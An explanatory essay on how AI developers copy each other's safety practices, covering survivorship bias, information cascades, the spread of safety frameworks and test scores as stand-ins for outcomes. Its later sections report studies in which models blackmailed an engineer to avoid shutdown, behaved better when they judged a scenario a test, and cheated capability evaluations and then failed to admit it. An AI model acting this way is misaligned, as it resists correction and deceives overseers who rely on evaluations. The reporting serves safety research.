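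Imagine 100 cautious companies and 100 bold ones. All the cautious companies score 50 on some measure of performance. Half the bold ones score 90 and half score 10, and any company that scores below 20 goes out of business.

| | Cautious companies | Bold companies |
|---|---|---|
| Number at the start | 100 | 100 |
| Average score, all companies | 50 | 50 |
| Number that survive | 100 | 50 |
| Average score, survivors | 50 | 90 |

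Boldness made no difference on average, but someone who studies only the survivors will conclude that it adds 40 points. Boldness can look just as good when it is harmful. If 80 of the bold companies had scored 10 and only 20 had scored 90, their true average would have been 26, but the survivors would still have averaged 90.

Someone who knew how many bold companies there were at the start could correct most of the error. In the first version, 50 of them disappeared, and each must have scored between 0 and 20. The average for all 100 must therefore lie between 45 and 55. This range is close to the true average, and it can be calculated without examining any of the failed companies.

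Denrell got the idea at a seminar, according to Krakovsky's (2004) article on this research for Stanford's business school. A speaker said that people who start several companies are unusually persistent and good at winning over skeptics, and Denrell thought that a person would need the same qualities to fail spectacularly. Krakovsky adds that failures also drop out of sight when a company survives but changes its approach, because it is then hard to find anyone still using the old one.

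Even observers who know about a failure may describe the same behavior differently depending on how it turned out. Denrell told Krakovsky that people call a decision visionary if it turned out well and reckless if it did not. Rosenzweig (2007), in *Misunderstanding the Nature of Company Performance*, gives the example of Dell, which topped *Fortune*'s list of the world's most admired companies in February 2005. Two years later its performance had slumped, and journalists were blaming complacency and hubris. An observer relying on press coverage would have judged Dell's management differently in each of those years, however little the management had changed.

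### Failures that companies survive

*Moonshots, Investment Booms, and Selection Bias in the Transmission of Cultural Traits* (Hirshleifer and Plotkin, 2020) models a situation closer to that of AI developers, in which companies survive their failures, which often remain hidden. Companies decide one after another whether to adopt a project. Each looks at the visible results of earlier adopters without realizing that successes are more likely to be visible than failures.

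The project is either good or bad. A good project succeeds with probability p, which is more than one-half, and a bad one with probability 1 − p. The ratio β is the chance that a success becomes visible divided by the chance that a failure does. If β is no greater than p/(1 − p), companies are certain to give up on a bad project eventually. If β is greater, there is some chance that they never will.

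For example, if p is 0.6, a bad project fails 60 percent of the time and the threshold is 1.5. Suppose successes are three times as visible as failures, a success gains as much as a failure loses, and companies start out 55 percent confident that the project is good. Two-thirds of the visible results of a bad project will then be successes. Companies stop adopting it only if visible failures at some point outnumber visible successes, so there is a 50 percent chance that they go on adopting it forever. If they could see every result, they would be certain to stop eventually.

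Observers could also avoid the mistake by taking missing results into account, which Hirshleifer and Plotkin compare to Sherlock Holmes's inference from a dog that did not bark. Suppose an observer thinks a project is equally likely to be good or bad, knows that a company has adopted it, and never hears how it went. If 90 percent of successes and 30 percent of failures become public, the observer should lower the estimated chance that the project is good to 42.5 percent, almost as low as the 40 percent that would follow a published failure. If only half of successes become public, silence should lower the estimate to just 48 percent.

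Hirshleifer and Plotkin's model shows that hidden failures are enough to keep a bad practice going. They did not fit it to data from real companies, so it does not show how often this happens.

### Why top performers can be poor models

In 2012 Denrell and Chengwei Liu made the stronger claim that the best performers may be less skilled, on average, than those just below them. Denrell explains that when success breeds further success, an extreme result is a sign of that process rather than of exceptional skill.

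The following example is much simpler than their model. Half of all companies operate in a steady market, where skilled companies score 70 and unskilled ones 40. The other half operate in a runaway market, where early luck decides everything and companies score either 100 or 10. Half the companies in each market are skilled. Only half of the companies that score 100 are skilled, while all of the companies that score 70 are. An observer who wants to copy a skilled company should therefore choose one that scored 70, the second-highest score.

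Warwick Business School's *Why following the market leader might not be your best business strategy* uses Microsoft as a real example. An introduction to IBM's chairman helped the company enter the computer market early on, and customers later kept choosing its products because they needed software compatible with what they already had. A competitor could copy all of Microsoft's management methods and still lack both advantages.

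*A normative theory of luck* (Liu and Tsay, 2023) describes some evidence from pop music, a study of 8,297 acts that appeared on the American Billboard chart between 1980 and 2008. After a top-20 hit, an act's next single reached only about 40th to 45th place on average. Acts whose single had reached between 22nd and 30th place had the best prospects for the next one, so record companies looking for talent would have done better to sign them than the acts with top-20 hits.

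Liu and Tsay accept that copying the most successful makes sense when they are better than the rest as well as luckier, which is often the case. Success can also be a misleading guide below the very top. In a survey of academics about the impact of published papers, Liu and Tsay found that among moderately highly cited papers, those with more citations could have less impact, especially in management research. Whether it is better to copy the second best therefore depends on how strongly early luck leads to further success, which observers of a young industry may not know.

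### Success and safety among AI developers

The data in these studies come from banks, pop charts and academic papers, and most of the other arguments rest on models. Applying them to AI developers is therefore an inference, though the main condition they describe is extreme in AI. Almost nobody can see how much harm a developer's safety practices prevent, even though everyone can see whether it is commercially successful.

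A developer's commercial success is weak evidence that its safety practices are good, though competitors that admire its products may assume they are. The success may owe a lot to early luck, especially if revenue pays for the computing power that produces the next successful model. A developer that is skilled at building popular products may also be poor at preventing harm. Popularity can even conflict with safety. Refusing few requests may help a model win customers, and competitors may copy this lenient setting along with everything else. The extra revenue would be easy to measure, while any extra harm might not be. Some companies will also copy a prominent developer just to look respectable, whether or not they believe its practices work.

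Denrell's argument needs some adjustment for AI developers, because few, if any, have disappeared through a safety failure. In the earlier example, a bold company that failed had a lower score and went out of business. But the harm from an AI model often falls on people outside the company, so a developer whose safeguards failed can keep growing. An observer with a complete list of AI developers and their revenues would still not know how much harm each one had caused or prevented.

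The hidden cases, then, are mainly failures that developers have not published and practices that they have dropped. Developers have good reason to publicize a test that caught a dangerous capability before release. When a test misses one, they may not know, and if they find out, they have less reason to say so. A near miss can even be recorded as a success if nobody asks how close it came to causing harm. In Hirshleifer and Plotkin's terms, β is probably well above 1 for safety tests, although nobody can calculate it without knowing how many failures are hidden.

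Practices that developers quietly abandon could mislead competitors just as much. If ten developers tried a monitoring tool, six dropped it without saying so and four described it in their published reports, competitors would see four apparently satisfied users. To correct for this, they would need to know that ten had tried it and why six stopped, because a tool that was too expensive may still have worked.

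When a developer announces a practice and never mentions it again, competitors can learn from the silence only if a success would probably have become public. A safeguard that deters attackers may leave its owner with nothing to report, so a developer may say nothing whether its practice worked or failed unnoticed.

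## Copying the majority and the leaders: how safety frameworks spread

A developer can learn little about safety from a competitor's clean record, and may learn the wrong thing from its commercial success. It could instead copy most of its competitors, or the most respected ones. The general case for this kind of imitation is strong, but it depends on a condition that AI safety does not meet.

### Why copying usually works

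In *Why Copy Others?*, Rendell and colleagues (2010) ran a computer tournament with a €10,000 first prize to find out how best to combine copying with trial and error. Entrants submitted 104 strategies for simulated agents in a changing environment. The agents could choose from 100 behaviors, only a few of which had high payoffs. In each round, an agent could try a new behavior to learn its payoff, observe another agent's behavior, or use a behavior it already knew. Agents earned payoffs only in rounds when they used a behavior they already knew.

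The winning strategy learned almost entirely by observation, though most theories predicted that a mixture of copying and trial and error would win. When the organizers altered the strategy to learn only by trial and error, it finished last among the ten finalists. In the first stage, agents learned nothing new from 53 percent of their observations, usually because they already knew the behavior. Strategies that relied on copying still did best, even when observers got no useful information about payoffs.

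The copiers did so well because the agents they watched knew their own payoffs and used the best behavior they had found. Given the tournament's distribution of payoffs, if a random behavior is worth 10 points on average, the better of two is worth 15 and the best of five about 23. Someone who copies an experienced agent benefits from that selection without having to test the behaviors. When Rendell and colleagues changed the simulation so that copiers could not benefit from this selection, copying did poorly. Copying can therefore work even when the copier can't see payoffs, as long as the agents it copies have seen their own.

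People can improve a technology that none of them understands. In one laboratory experiment, French university students worked in chains of five to make a wheel roll down a track as fast as possible by moving four weights along its spokes. Each student after the first saw the previous student's last two designs and how well those designs had done. From the first student to the fifth, the average speed rose from about 124 to 146 meters an hour, close to the maximum of 154, but scores on a test of how the wheel worked did not improve. In some chains, students could also pass on a written theory. This did not make the wheels noticeably faster. Students who inherited a theory about one feature of the wheel tried a narrower range of designs and understood the other feature less well.

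The students did not need understanding because they could measure their results with a stopwatch. In a related online experiment, *The emergence and adaptive use of prestige*, 225 people answered quiz questions. Those who copied more scored higher when they had information about other people's success. Without it, there was no strong evidence that copying helped. This comparison was exploratory and the difference was small, so it gives only modest support to the idea that copying depends on visible results.

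The strategies that won Rendell's tournament tended to produce low average payoffs when every agent used them, because they relied on others to make discoveries. Economists call this a free-rider problem, in which people experiment less because they can watch someone else's experiments. *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making* reports mixed experimental evidence on how often this happens. Among AI developers, the danger would be that each company adopts a safeguard because the others have it, and none pays to study whether it works.

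### How useless remedies spread

Medicine shows what can happen when people copy practices whose results are hard to judge. *From Traditional Medicine to Witchcraft* (Tanaka, Kendal and Laland, 2009) models the spread of home remedies among sick people. Observers in the model copy remedies they see others use without trying to work out whether they helped, since the other person may have had a different illness or might have recovered anyway. They are therefore more likely to pick up a remedy that sick people use often. Each user later judges the remedy from personal experience, and the less it helps, the sooner the user is likely to give it up.

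A remedy can spread widely if each user wins over more than one new user on average. Suppose people win over one new user a month while they are taking a remedy, and stop taking it when they get well. If a remedy cures people in two weeks, each user wins over about half a new user on average, and the remedy dies out. People who take a useless remedy stay ill for longer. Some give up on it, but if the average user continues for six weeks, each wins over 1.5 new users on average and the remedy spreads. Tanaka and colleagues found that useless and even harmful treatments could spread more than effective ones in this way.

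In their model, effective treatments have the advantage if people go on recommending or displaying a treatment after they recover, or if the illness keeps coming back, so that a satisfied user has many chances to convert others. Useless treatments do best when people usually recover without help and rarely abandon a remedy. Preventive treatments are at a particular disadvantage, because the better they work, the fewer relapses there are and the less often anyone sees them in use. Tanaka and colleagues contrast treatments with tools and ways of finding food, where an observer can see a better product or a bigger harvest.

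The comparison with AI safety has limits. Developers keep using a safeguard that works, so it need not disappear from view as a cure does. But in the model, a useless remedy is kept from spreading only by users who abandon it because they are still ill. A developer with a useless safeguard gets no such warning, so its competitors will keep seeing it in use.

### How careful companies can all be wrong

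The observers in Tanaka's model copy without much thought. Companies that reason carefully can also settle on the wrong practice through an information cascade, a run of decisions in which each actor follows earlier ones and ignores its own evidence. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) introduced the term, and Abhijit Banerjee independently developed a similar model at about the same time.

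Suppose a safety practice is as likely to be worth adopting as not. Companies decide one after another whether to adopt it. Each runs a private test that gives the right answer 60 percent of the time, and each can see what earlier companies decided but not their test results.

1. The first company has only its own test, so it follows the result.
2. The second company can infer the first one's result from its decision. If its own test agrees, it does the same. If not, the two results cancel out and it tosses a coin.
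3. If the first two companies both adopted the practice, the third adopts it too, even if its own test was unfavorable. That result only cancels out the first company's favorable one, and the second company's decision still counts in favor of adoption.
4. The fourth company learns nothing from the third, which would have adopted the practice whatever its test showed. It is in the same position, so it also adopts, and so does every company after it.

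A cascade of rejections can start the same way. If the first two companies disagree, their decisions cancel out, and the third company is in the same position as the first was.

To see how often a cascade goes wrong, suppose the practice is useless. The first company has a 40 percent chance of getting a wrong test result and adopting it. The second then adopts it if its own test is also wrong (40 percent), or if its test is right but the coin flip favors adoption (30 percent). The chance that both adopt is therefore 0.4 × 0.7, or 28 percent. By the same reasoning, the chance that both correctly reject it is 0.6 × 0.8, or 48 percent. In the remaining 24 percent of cases they disagree, and the process restarts with the same odds. So 28 of every 76 cascades, or about 37 percent, are wrong.

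The next table applies the formula from Bikhchandani and colleagues to tests of different accuracy. For comparison, the last column shows how often twelve companies would be wrong if they shared their test results and all followed the majority, tossing a coin to break a tie.

| Accuracy of each private test | Wrong cascades | Wrong decisions if twelve companies share results |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 49% | 47% |
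| 60% | 37% | 25% |
| 70% | 25% | 8% |
| 80% | 14% | 1% |
| 90% | 6% | less than 0.1% |

Sharing results helps a great deal if the companies' tests are reasonably accurate, but makes almost no difference if they are only 51 percent accurate. Developers' evidence about preventing catastrophes is probably closer to the less accurate end of the table, since even two years without an accident barely helps distinguish a good practice from one ten times worse. If so, developers would gain more from finding better ways to test their safeguards than from telling each other everything they know.

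Imitation may discourage AI developers from collecting their own evidence about safety practices. In *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a survey of three decades of research, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) point out that when evidence takes time or money to collect, people who can watch others have less reason to collect their own.

Cascades are also fragile. The companies in a cascade all rely on the evidence of a few early companies, so a small amount of new public information can reverse the whole industry's behavior. Conformity is more likely to survive a small shock when it comes from penalties for being different or from a preference for conforming.

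### Copying to look legitimate

A company may also copy a practice without believing it works. In 1983 the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued that organizations in the same field become so similar because governments and powerful partners press them to conform, uncertain organizations imitate those that seem successful, and professionals with the same training bring the same ideas wherever they work. Conforming makes an organization easier for others to accept, whether or not it gets better at its work.

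Publishing a safety framework gives an AI developer a visible payoff. When a legislator, customer or job applicant asks how the company guards against catastrophe, its staff can point to the framework. They will soon see whether that answer satisfies the person asking, though they may never find out whether the framework prevented any harm.

### From one framework to twelve

METR, an organization outside the AI companies, proposed safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That month, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks, and four more joined later.

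Twelve of the twenty had done so by December 2025. Stelling and colleagues list six that had promised a framework but not published one, including the French developer Mistral AI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Two other prominent Chinese developers, Alibaba and DeepSeek, had neither promised nor published one.

METR compared the twelve frameworks and found nine common elements. In the table below, a capability threshold is a level of ability at which a model becomes dangerous enough to need new safeguards. Model weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who steals them can run the model.

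| Element | Frameworks that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards for models in use | 12 |
| Internal or external oversight | 12 |
| A plan for updating the framework | 12 |
| Protection of model weights against theft | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| A schedule for testing | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Testing designed to reveal a model's full abilities | 7 |

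The frameworks also cover many of the same dangers. In METR's summary, eleven of the twelve include biological weapons or a broader category that contains them, and eleven include cyberattacks or malicious software. They agree less on newer risks. Only six explicitly list AI that automates AI research. Google DeepMind includes harmful manipulation and misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Cohere, a Canadian company that sells mainly to businesses, concentrates on harms such as malware, child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination.

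Frameworks with the same elements can also lead to different decisions. A model might give a novice substantial help in making a known biological weapon, but no more than rival models already give. OpenAI measures such help against the tools available in 2021, so the model would cross its "High" threshold and need strong safeguards. Meta's most serious threshold applies only if a model would uniquely make an attack possible, so the same model might not reach it. Companies also measure abilities differently. Magic and xAI rely heavily on benchmark scores, while Microsoft uses qualitative descriptions because it considers them more flexible.

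Frameworks kept changing after METR's comparison. In February 2026 Anthropic removed its commitment to pause development unilaterally and explained its reasons at length. By then publication was no longer purely voluntary. A California law requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice must submit a framework to regulators.

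### Grading the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues divided their 65 criteria among four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analyzing them, treating them, and governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. A framework could score from 0 percent, for no mention of the subject, to 100 percent on each criterion. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider." One researcher did the initial scoring in the first three areas, another scored governance, and two more reviewed all the results.

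Anthropic came first with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33 percent and G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, with 24 percent. Meta scored 21 percent, Google DeepMind 20, Microsoft and Amazon 18, xAI and Nvidia 16, Magic 11, Naver 10 and Cohere 8. The low scores are unsurprising because the criteria describe what older high-risk industries took decades to develop. The ranking also depends on what is graded. AI Lab Watch, a website that grades a wider range of company behavior, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta only 5.

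Judging by the scores, companies could improve more by copying each other in governance than in risk analysis. The typical company scored 20 percent in governance, but would have scored 75 percent if it had adopted the best commitment from each of its peers. Companies could borrow governance practices with a long history in banking and aviation, such as risk committees and internal audits. In risk analysis, copying the best commitments would have raised the typical score only from 17 percent to 39 percent. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the methods needed may not have been invented yet.

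Companies had almost no examples to copy of processes for discovering kinds of risk that nobody has yet thought of. Nine of the twelve companies scored zero on this criterion, and the other three scored no more than 10 percent. OpenAI promised a dedicated effort of this kind in an early version of its framework but left it out of later versions. When companies copy each other's latest documents, the industry can lose a practice this way without anyone showing that it had failed.

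Smaller companies made some of the best commitments, and developers that copy only the leaders would miss them. On 16 of the 65 criteria, a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta got the top score. But a company with less capable models may find it easier to make ambitious promises because it is less likely to have to keep them soon.

Companies can also copy each other's weaknesses. In 2025 Google DeepMind added a provision that allows it to consider how much risk a model adds relative to competitors' models when deciding whether to release it. Under the version of Anthropic's framework that Stelling and colleagues graded, the company might lower its required safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones, though it would then acknowledge the danger and press the US government to act. Such clauses have a reasonable justification, since a cautious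 company that falls behind may not make the world much safer. But if several companies have them, one company's decision to lower its standards allows the others to lower theirs.

### Whether companies keep their promises

A good framework does little if the company ignores it. xAI, for example, promised in its framework to share test results, but released its model Grok 4 without the usual report on them. An earlier set of promises shows how common such gaps may be. In 2023 fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on subjects such as testing models before release, sharing information about risks and protecting model weights. Apple joined them in 2024.

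In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the original document's wording. They then looked for evidence in what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers independently scored each company on every indicator. They agreed 76 percent of the time, and the whole team settled the other cases.

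The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest at 83 percent, ahead of Anthropic at 80, Google at 77 and Microsoft at 73. Apple scored lowest at 13 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other ten companies. Companies that signed in the first round averaged 69 percent, while those that signed in the second averaged 45 percent.

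Some of these figures mean less than they seem to. The companies scored 92 percent on labeling AI-generated audio and images, but many got full marks because they did not make models that generate either. Protection of model weights had the lowest average, 17 percent, and eleven companies scored zero. Several of those hardly develop models, and others may have withheld details for security reasons. Wang and colleagues counted a commitment as unmet if they found no public evidence for it, so a company that kept its practices private would score badly even if it had met its commitments.

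All sixteen companies published information about what their models could do, which is also good marketing. All of them belonged to a forum for sharing information, but only seven showed that their forum shared information about risks, and only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. It is much easier to copy other companies by joining a forum than to hand over information that may embarrass the company or help a rival.

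Eight companies appear in both studies, and they rank in a similar order. This could mean that companies with more detailed frameworks also behave better. But both groups of researchers relied on what companies published, so the similarity may partly reflect how much each company publishes.

### Why the frameworks are alike

The similarity of the twelve frameworks has several possible explanations, and more than one may be true. Each predicts something different.

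| Explanation | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Information cascade | Later companies follow earlier ones despite contrary evidence of their own, and a small piece of news can make many change course |
| Search for legitimacy | Companies adopt the parts that outsiders notice and neglect costly parts that few people check |
| Legal pressure | Frameworks appear and converge after new rules, mainly where those rules apply |
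| Shared staff and advisers | The closest resemblance is between companies with the same advisers, former employees or industry body |
| Sound reasoning reached independently | Companies without contact reach similar conclusions, support them with their own evidence, and agree most where the evidence is strongest |

The history only partly fits a simple cascade. The first three companies published one after another, as in the model, but sixteen made their promise at the same event, with governments watching. Companies also explain their choices and can adopt a weak or a strong framework, so competitors learn more than whether a company adopted one. A better test would be how the industry responds to a shock, such as Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment in 2026. In a cascade, others should soon follow. But they might also follow because they found Anthropic's published reasons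 convincing, or because they no longer feared looking worse than the company that invented the practice.

There is more support for the idea that companies adopt frameworks to gain legitimacy. All twelve frameworks include some form of oversight, but Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the companies zero for internal audits, and eight had no senior executive in charge of risk. There is a similar gap between joining a forum and sharing information through it. But vague promises do not prove that a company cares only about appearances. Developers may avoid firm commitments because they are unsure what will work, or because a broken promise could now lead to a fine.

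Legal pressure cannot explain the origin of frameworks, since the first three appeared before either the California law or the European code of practice. The companies that wrote them may still have hoped to influence future rules, or to show that rules were unnecessary. Since then, the law has given companies a reason to keep the same basic elements, however useful those are. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework in December 2025, which Stelling and colleagues considered less comprehensive than the company's voluntary one. If other companies did the same, their legal documents could become more alike while their practices remained different.

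There is direct evidence that advisers influence safety frameworks. METR proposed the idea that Anthropic first put into practice. SaferAI, where Stelling and colleagues graded the frameworks, had helped write G42's, which came third. That help may have improved the framework, or only made it match SaferAI's idea of a good one. The Frontier Model Forum has published guides to implementing frameworks, and its members scored well on the White House commitments. But the members also include the largest developers and the earliest to sign, so membership may not be the reason.

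Independent reasoning is the hardest explanation to test, because anyone writing a framework after 2023 could read the earlier ones. Companies do have their own evidence about the dangers. OpenAI, for instance, concluded from its tests that one of its systems, before safeguards were added, was close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Such results give several companies good reason to worry about the same thing, but they do not show that a framework is an effective response.

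The evidence suggests that outside advisers supplied the basic design of safety frameworks, public promises to governments spread it, and the law has since made it harder to abandon. The companies' own reasoning probably had more influence on which dangers they chose to cover.

### What twelve similar frameworks prove

How much an observer can learn from this agreement depends on how the companies reached it. Suppose the observer starts out thinking there is an even chance that such frameworks work, and each company has private evidence that is right 60 percent of the time. If all twelve companies decided independently, each adoption is 1.5 times as likely when frameworks work as when they don't. Together, the adoptions give a likelihood ratio of 1.5^12, or about 130, so the observer should be more than 99 percent confident that frameworks work.

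The observer would see the same twelve documents if a cascade began after the first two companies, but the other ten adoptions would then add no evidence. The ratio would be 0.48 divided by 0.28, or 1.7, and the observer's confidence should rise only to 63 percent. The documents would also be the same if every company published a framework because a government asked for one, and would have done so whatever its evidence. The ratio would then be 1, and the observer's confidence should not change.

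If the eight signatories without a framework had each decided against publishing one based on their own evidence, the ratio in the independent case would fall from 130 to 1.5^4, or about 5. But they may equally have been slow or felt little pressure to keep their word, in which case their failure to publish would not be evidence either way.

When a company departs from the majority and explains why, its competitors can check its reasoning. Cohere left out nuclear weapons and self-replicating AI because, it said, research on how likely such dangers are lacked mature methods and clear theories of how harm would occur. Cohere had the lowest score of the twelve, and its judgment may be wrong. But other developers can examine the research and decide for themselves, which they cannot do with a framework that merely repeats what others have promised.

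## Test scores and safety arguments as stand-ins for outcomes

A developer that wants better evidence than its competitors' choices provide can test a model before release and treat the result as a sign of how the model will behave later. The score is an observable stand-in for an outcome nobody can see. Organizations in many fields also assign value to intermediate results and learn from those when final results come late or never.

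### Learning when the payoff comes last

Denrell, Fang and Levinthal (2004) studied this kind of learning in *From T-Mazes to Labyrinths*. In a T-shaped maze, an animal picks a branch and immediately finds food or doesn't. In a labyrinth, most turns lead only to another turn, and an animal that finds food still has to work out which turns helped. Computer scientists call this the credit assignment problem.

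The researchers simulated an organization searching for the right setting of ten switches. There are 1,024 combinations, and only one has a payoff. In each period the organization can flip one switch or leave them all alone, and nothing tells it whether it is getting closer. When it finds the solution, it starts again from a random combination but keeps what it has learned. After every move, it revises the value it gives that move:

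new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (payoff + γ × value of the best next move)

Here α is the speed of learning, set at 0.2, and γ determines how much credit passes back from later moves to earlier ones. The organization learns only from the payoff if γ is 0, but if γ is 0.9, it also values a move more for leading to a position it already considers promising.

The first search took more than 1,000 periods on average. By the hundredth search, organizations that learned only from the payoff needed about 192 periods, while those that also valued intermediate positions needed about 22. Their knowledge was still patchy, and they often wandered at random until they reached a position they recognized. But when they used what they knew, 92 percent of their moves brought them closer to the solution.

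Denrell and colleagues compare this with an example from the economist Herbert Simon. A safe with ten dials of 100 settings each has 100^10 combinations, far too many to try. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, a burglar needs only about 500 tries. The clicks are useful because they correspond to the combination, and the burglar can check that they do by trying the door.

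The same learning rule can also spread a mistake. Suppose a developer believes that passing a safety test is worth 1, and a new training method leads to a pass. With the settings above, the value the developer gives the method rises from 0 to 0.18 after one pass and 0.32 after two, and approaches 0.9 with repetition. The increase is the same whether or not a pass prevents any harm. In the simulation, all values start at zero and become positive only after the organization has reached the real payoff, but a developer guarding against catastrophe has to assume the value of a pass from the start.

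Crediting too many earlier actions for a success causes trouble even when the payoff is real. When the simulated organizations credited the last 30 moves before a solution, they improved quickly at first but ended up slower than those that credited moves one step at a time. Many of the 30 moves were random wandering, which the organizations then repeated as a routine. A developer that credits everything it did before a trouble-free release makes the same mistake.

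Newcomers who do not share the old beliefs can help break such a routine, but they can greatly slow the search at first. In one version of the simulation, organizations that had credited 50 moves at a time then replaced about a tenth of their members. The search initially took roughly ten times as long, and eventually became only a few periods faster than before the replacement.

Denrell and colleagues left out the case where early feedback is available but misleading. That case matters a lot for AI because a developer can often raise a test score without making its model safer.

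### How Anthropic improved a score in two ways

In 2025 Anthropic reported that AI models from several companies sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training this behavior out of Anthropic's Claude models. Most of the experiments described here used Claude Sonnet 4, whose initial training ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario. The main score was the model's average rate of misbehavior in three kinds of dilemma, where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

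The researchers first generated thousands of dilemmas similar to those in the test and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did nothing wrong. This reduced misbehavior only from 22 to 15 percent. They then generated new answers with extra instructions that encouraged the assistant to reason about its values, and removed those instructions before training. The rate fell to about 3 percent, and to about 1 percent with more data.

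Next they trained the model on conversations that looked much less like the test. In these, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice, but the assistant never had to act in a dilemma of its own. This training lowered the score just as much with a small fraction of the data. The table gives the amount of data in tokens, the word fragments that models process.

| Training data | Similarity to the test | Tokens | Misbehavior on the test |
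|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | – | 22% |
| Good behavior in dilemmas | High | 30 million | 15% |
| Good behavior with ethical reasoning | High | About 30 million | 3% |
| Good behavior with ethical reasoning, larger set | High | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | Low | 3 million | About 1% |

Judged by test scores alone, the last two methods were equally good, except for the cost of the data. They differed on a broader automated audit, which covered many other kinds of misbehavior. The model trained to give advice had the best overall result, while Kutasov and colleagues report that training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehavior on the separate audits. They saw a similar pattern in released products. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on test-like dilemmas, had a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations far from its training it still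 misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

A competitor that saw only Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate could easily have copied the wrong method. The simplest way to improve a score is to train on more cases like the test, and this would have seemed to work. Kutasov and colleagues consider this kind of training risky because it makes misbehavior harder to detect without reducing it much overall.

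They also tested which parts of the better method mattered by leaving out one step at a time, which is called ablation. To produce the advice conversations, Claude drafted and revised the user's question, answered it, and then rewrote the answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants Claude to behave. Skipping the final rewrite raised the rate of misbehavior on the test from about 1 percent to 19 percent. When they skipped revising the question, the rate was 2 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Results like these are much more useful to a developer copying the method than a finished model's score, because they link the outcome to a particular step.

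A competitor with the full recipe might still get a different result. Kutasov and colleagues caution that other companies' models may respond differently, and that undocumented details of Anthropic's training may matter. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models can receive identical alignment training, the stage meant to instill good values, and still adopt different values because they were trained on different documents at an earlier stage. A competitor that copied only the alignment training could therefore end up with a model that has different values.

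Teaching a model reasons seems to have carried over to new situations better than teaching it answers. But the evidence is another set of tests, and Kutasov and colleagues say they cannot rule out harmful behavior in situations that none of their tests cover. Jack Lindsey gives a less encouraging assessment in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), written for Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models. The team thinks that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

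### When a model recognizes a test

A score is weaker evidence if the model behaves differently when it believes it is being tested. In *Agentic Misalignment*, the 2025 study that introduced the blackmail scenario, Anthropic's researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether its situation was real. The model used blackmail in 55 percent of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those in which it said it was a test.

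Suppose those two rates never change. If the model classifies half of its runs as tests, its overall blackmail rate is 31 percent. If a later version classifies 90 percent of its runs as tests, the overall rate falls to 11 percent, even though the model is just as likely to blackmail someone in runs it classifies as real. Competitors would see a large improvement and might copy whatever the developer had done between the two versions.

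The researchers sorted the runs by the model's statements about its situation, so some other feature of those runs could explain part of the difference. Such statements may also be a poor guide to what drives a model's behavior.

A model that mistakes a real situation for fiction could instead look worse than it would be in ordinary use. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude treated the blackmail scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and did what AI characters in such stories tend to do. In a related test, Claude misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a different name.

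In 2026, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, faced a similar uncertainty after giving models internet access and turning off some safeguards. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), they did not know when an agent had understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test. If the agent knew its actions were real, other developers may need to change how they train models. If it thought its actions were fictional, those developers may also need to change how they set up their tests.

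Tests based on real conversations are likely to contain fewer clues that they are tests. OpenAI's simulations of deployment work this way, and the company could check them against real use, which is rarely possible. But most users never put a model in a position to blackmail anyone, so tests of extreme behavior will probably still rely on invented situations.

Models can also distort capability tests by cheating. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in every one of the institute's capability evaluations. A model may seem to have solved a hard problem when it actually found the solution online or broke into the scoring software. Unlike sandbagging, which hides an ability, this kind of cheating makes a developer that misses it overestimate the model's skill at the task. The developer may also fail to notice that the model is good at getting around restrictions.

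Asking a model whether it cheated doesn't help much. CyberScoop reports that models in AISI's tests failed to acknowledge their cheating, and that fewer than half said it was wrong when a user challenged them. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) points out that people and AI judges can miss cheating too. It plants loopholes in a set of programming tasks so that software can reliably detect when a model uses one, but a model may also find loopholes that nobody planted.

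### Testing a competitor's models

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tried another way to improve their evidence, with each running its own safety tests on the other's models. Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* describes this as a first for rival AI companies. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies temporarily relaxed some external safeguards so the other could examine the models more directly.

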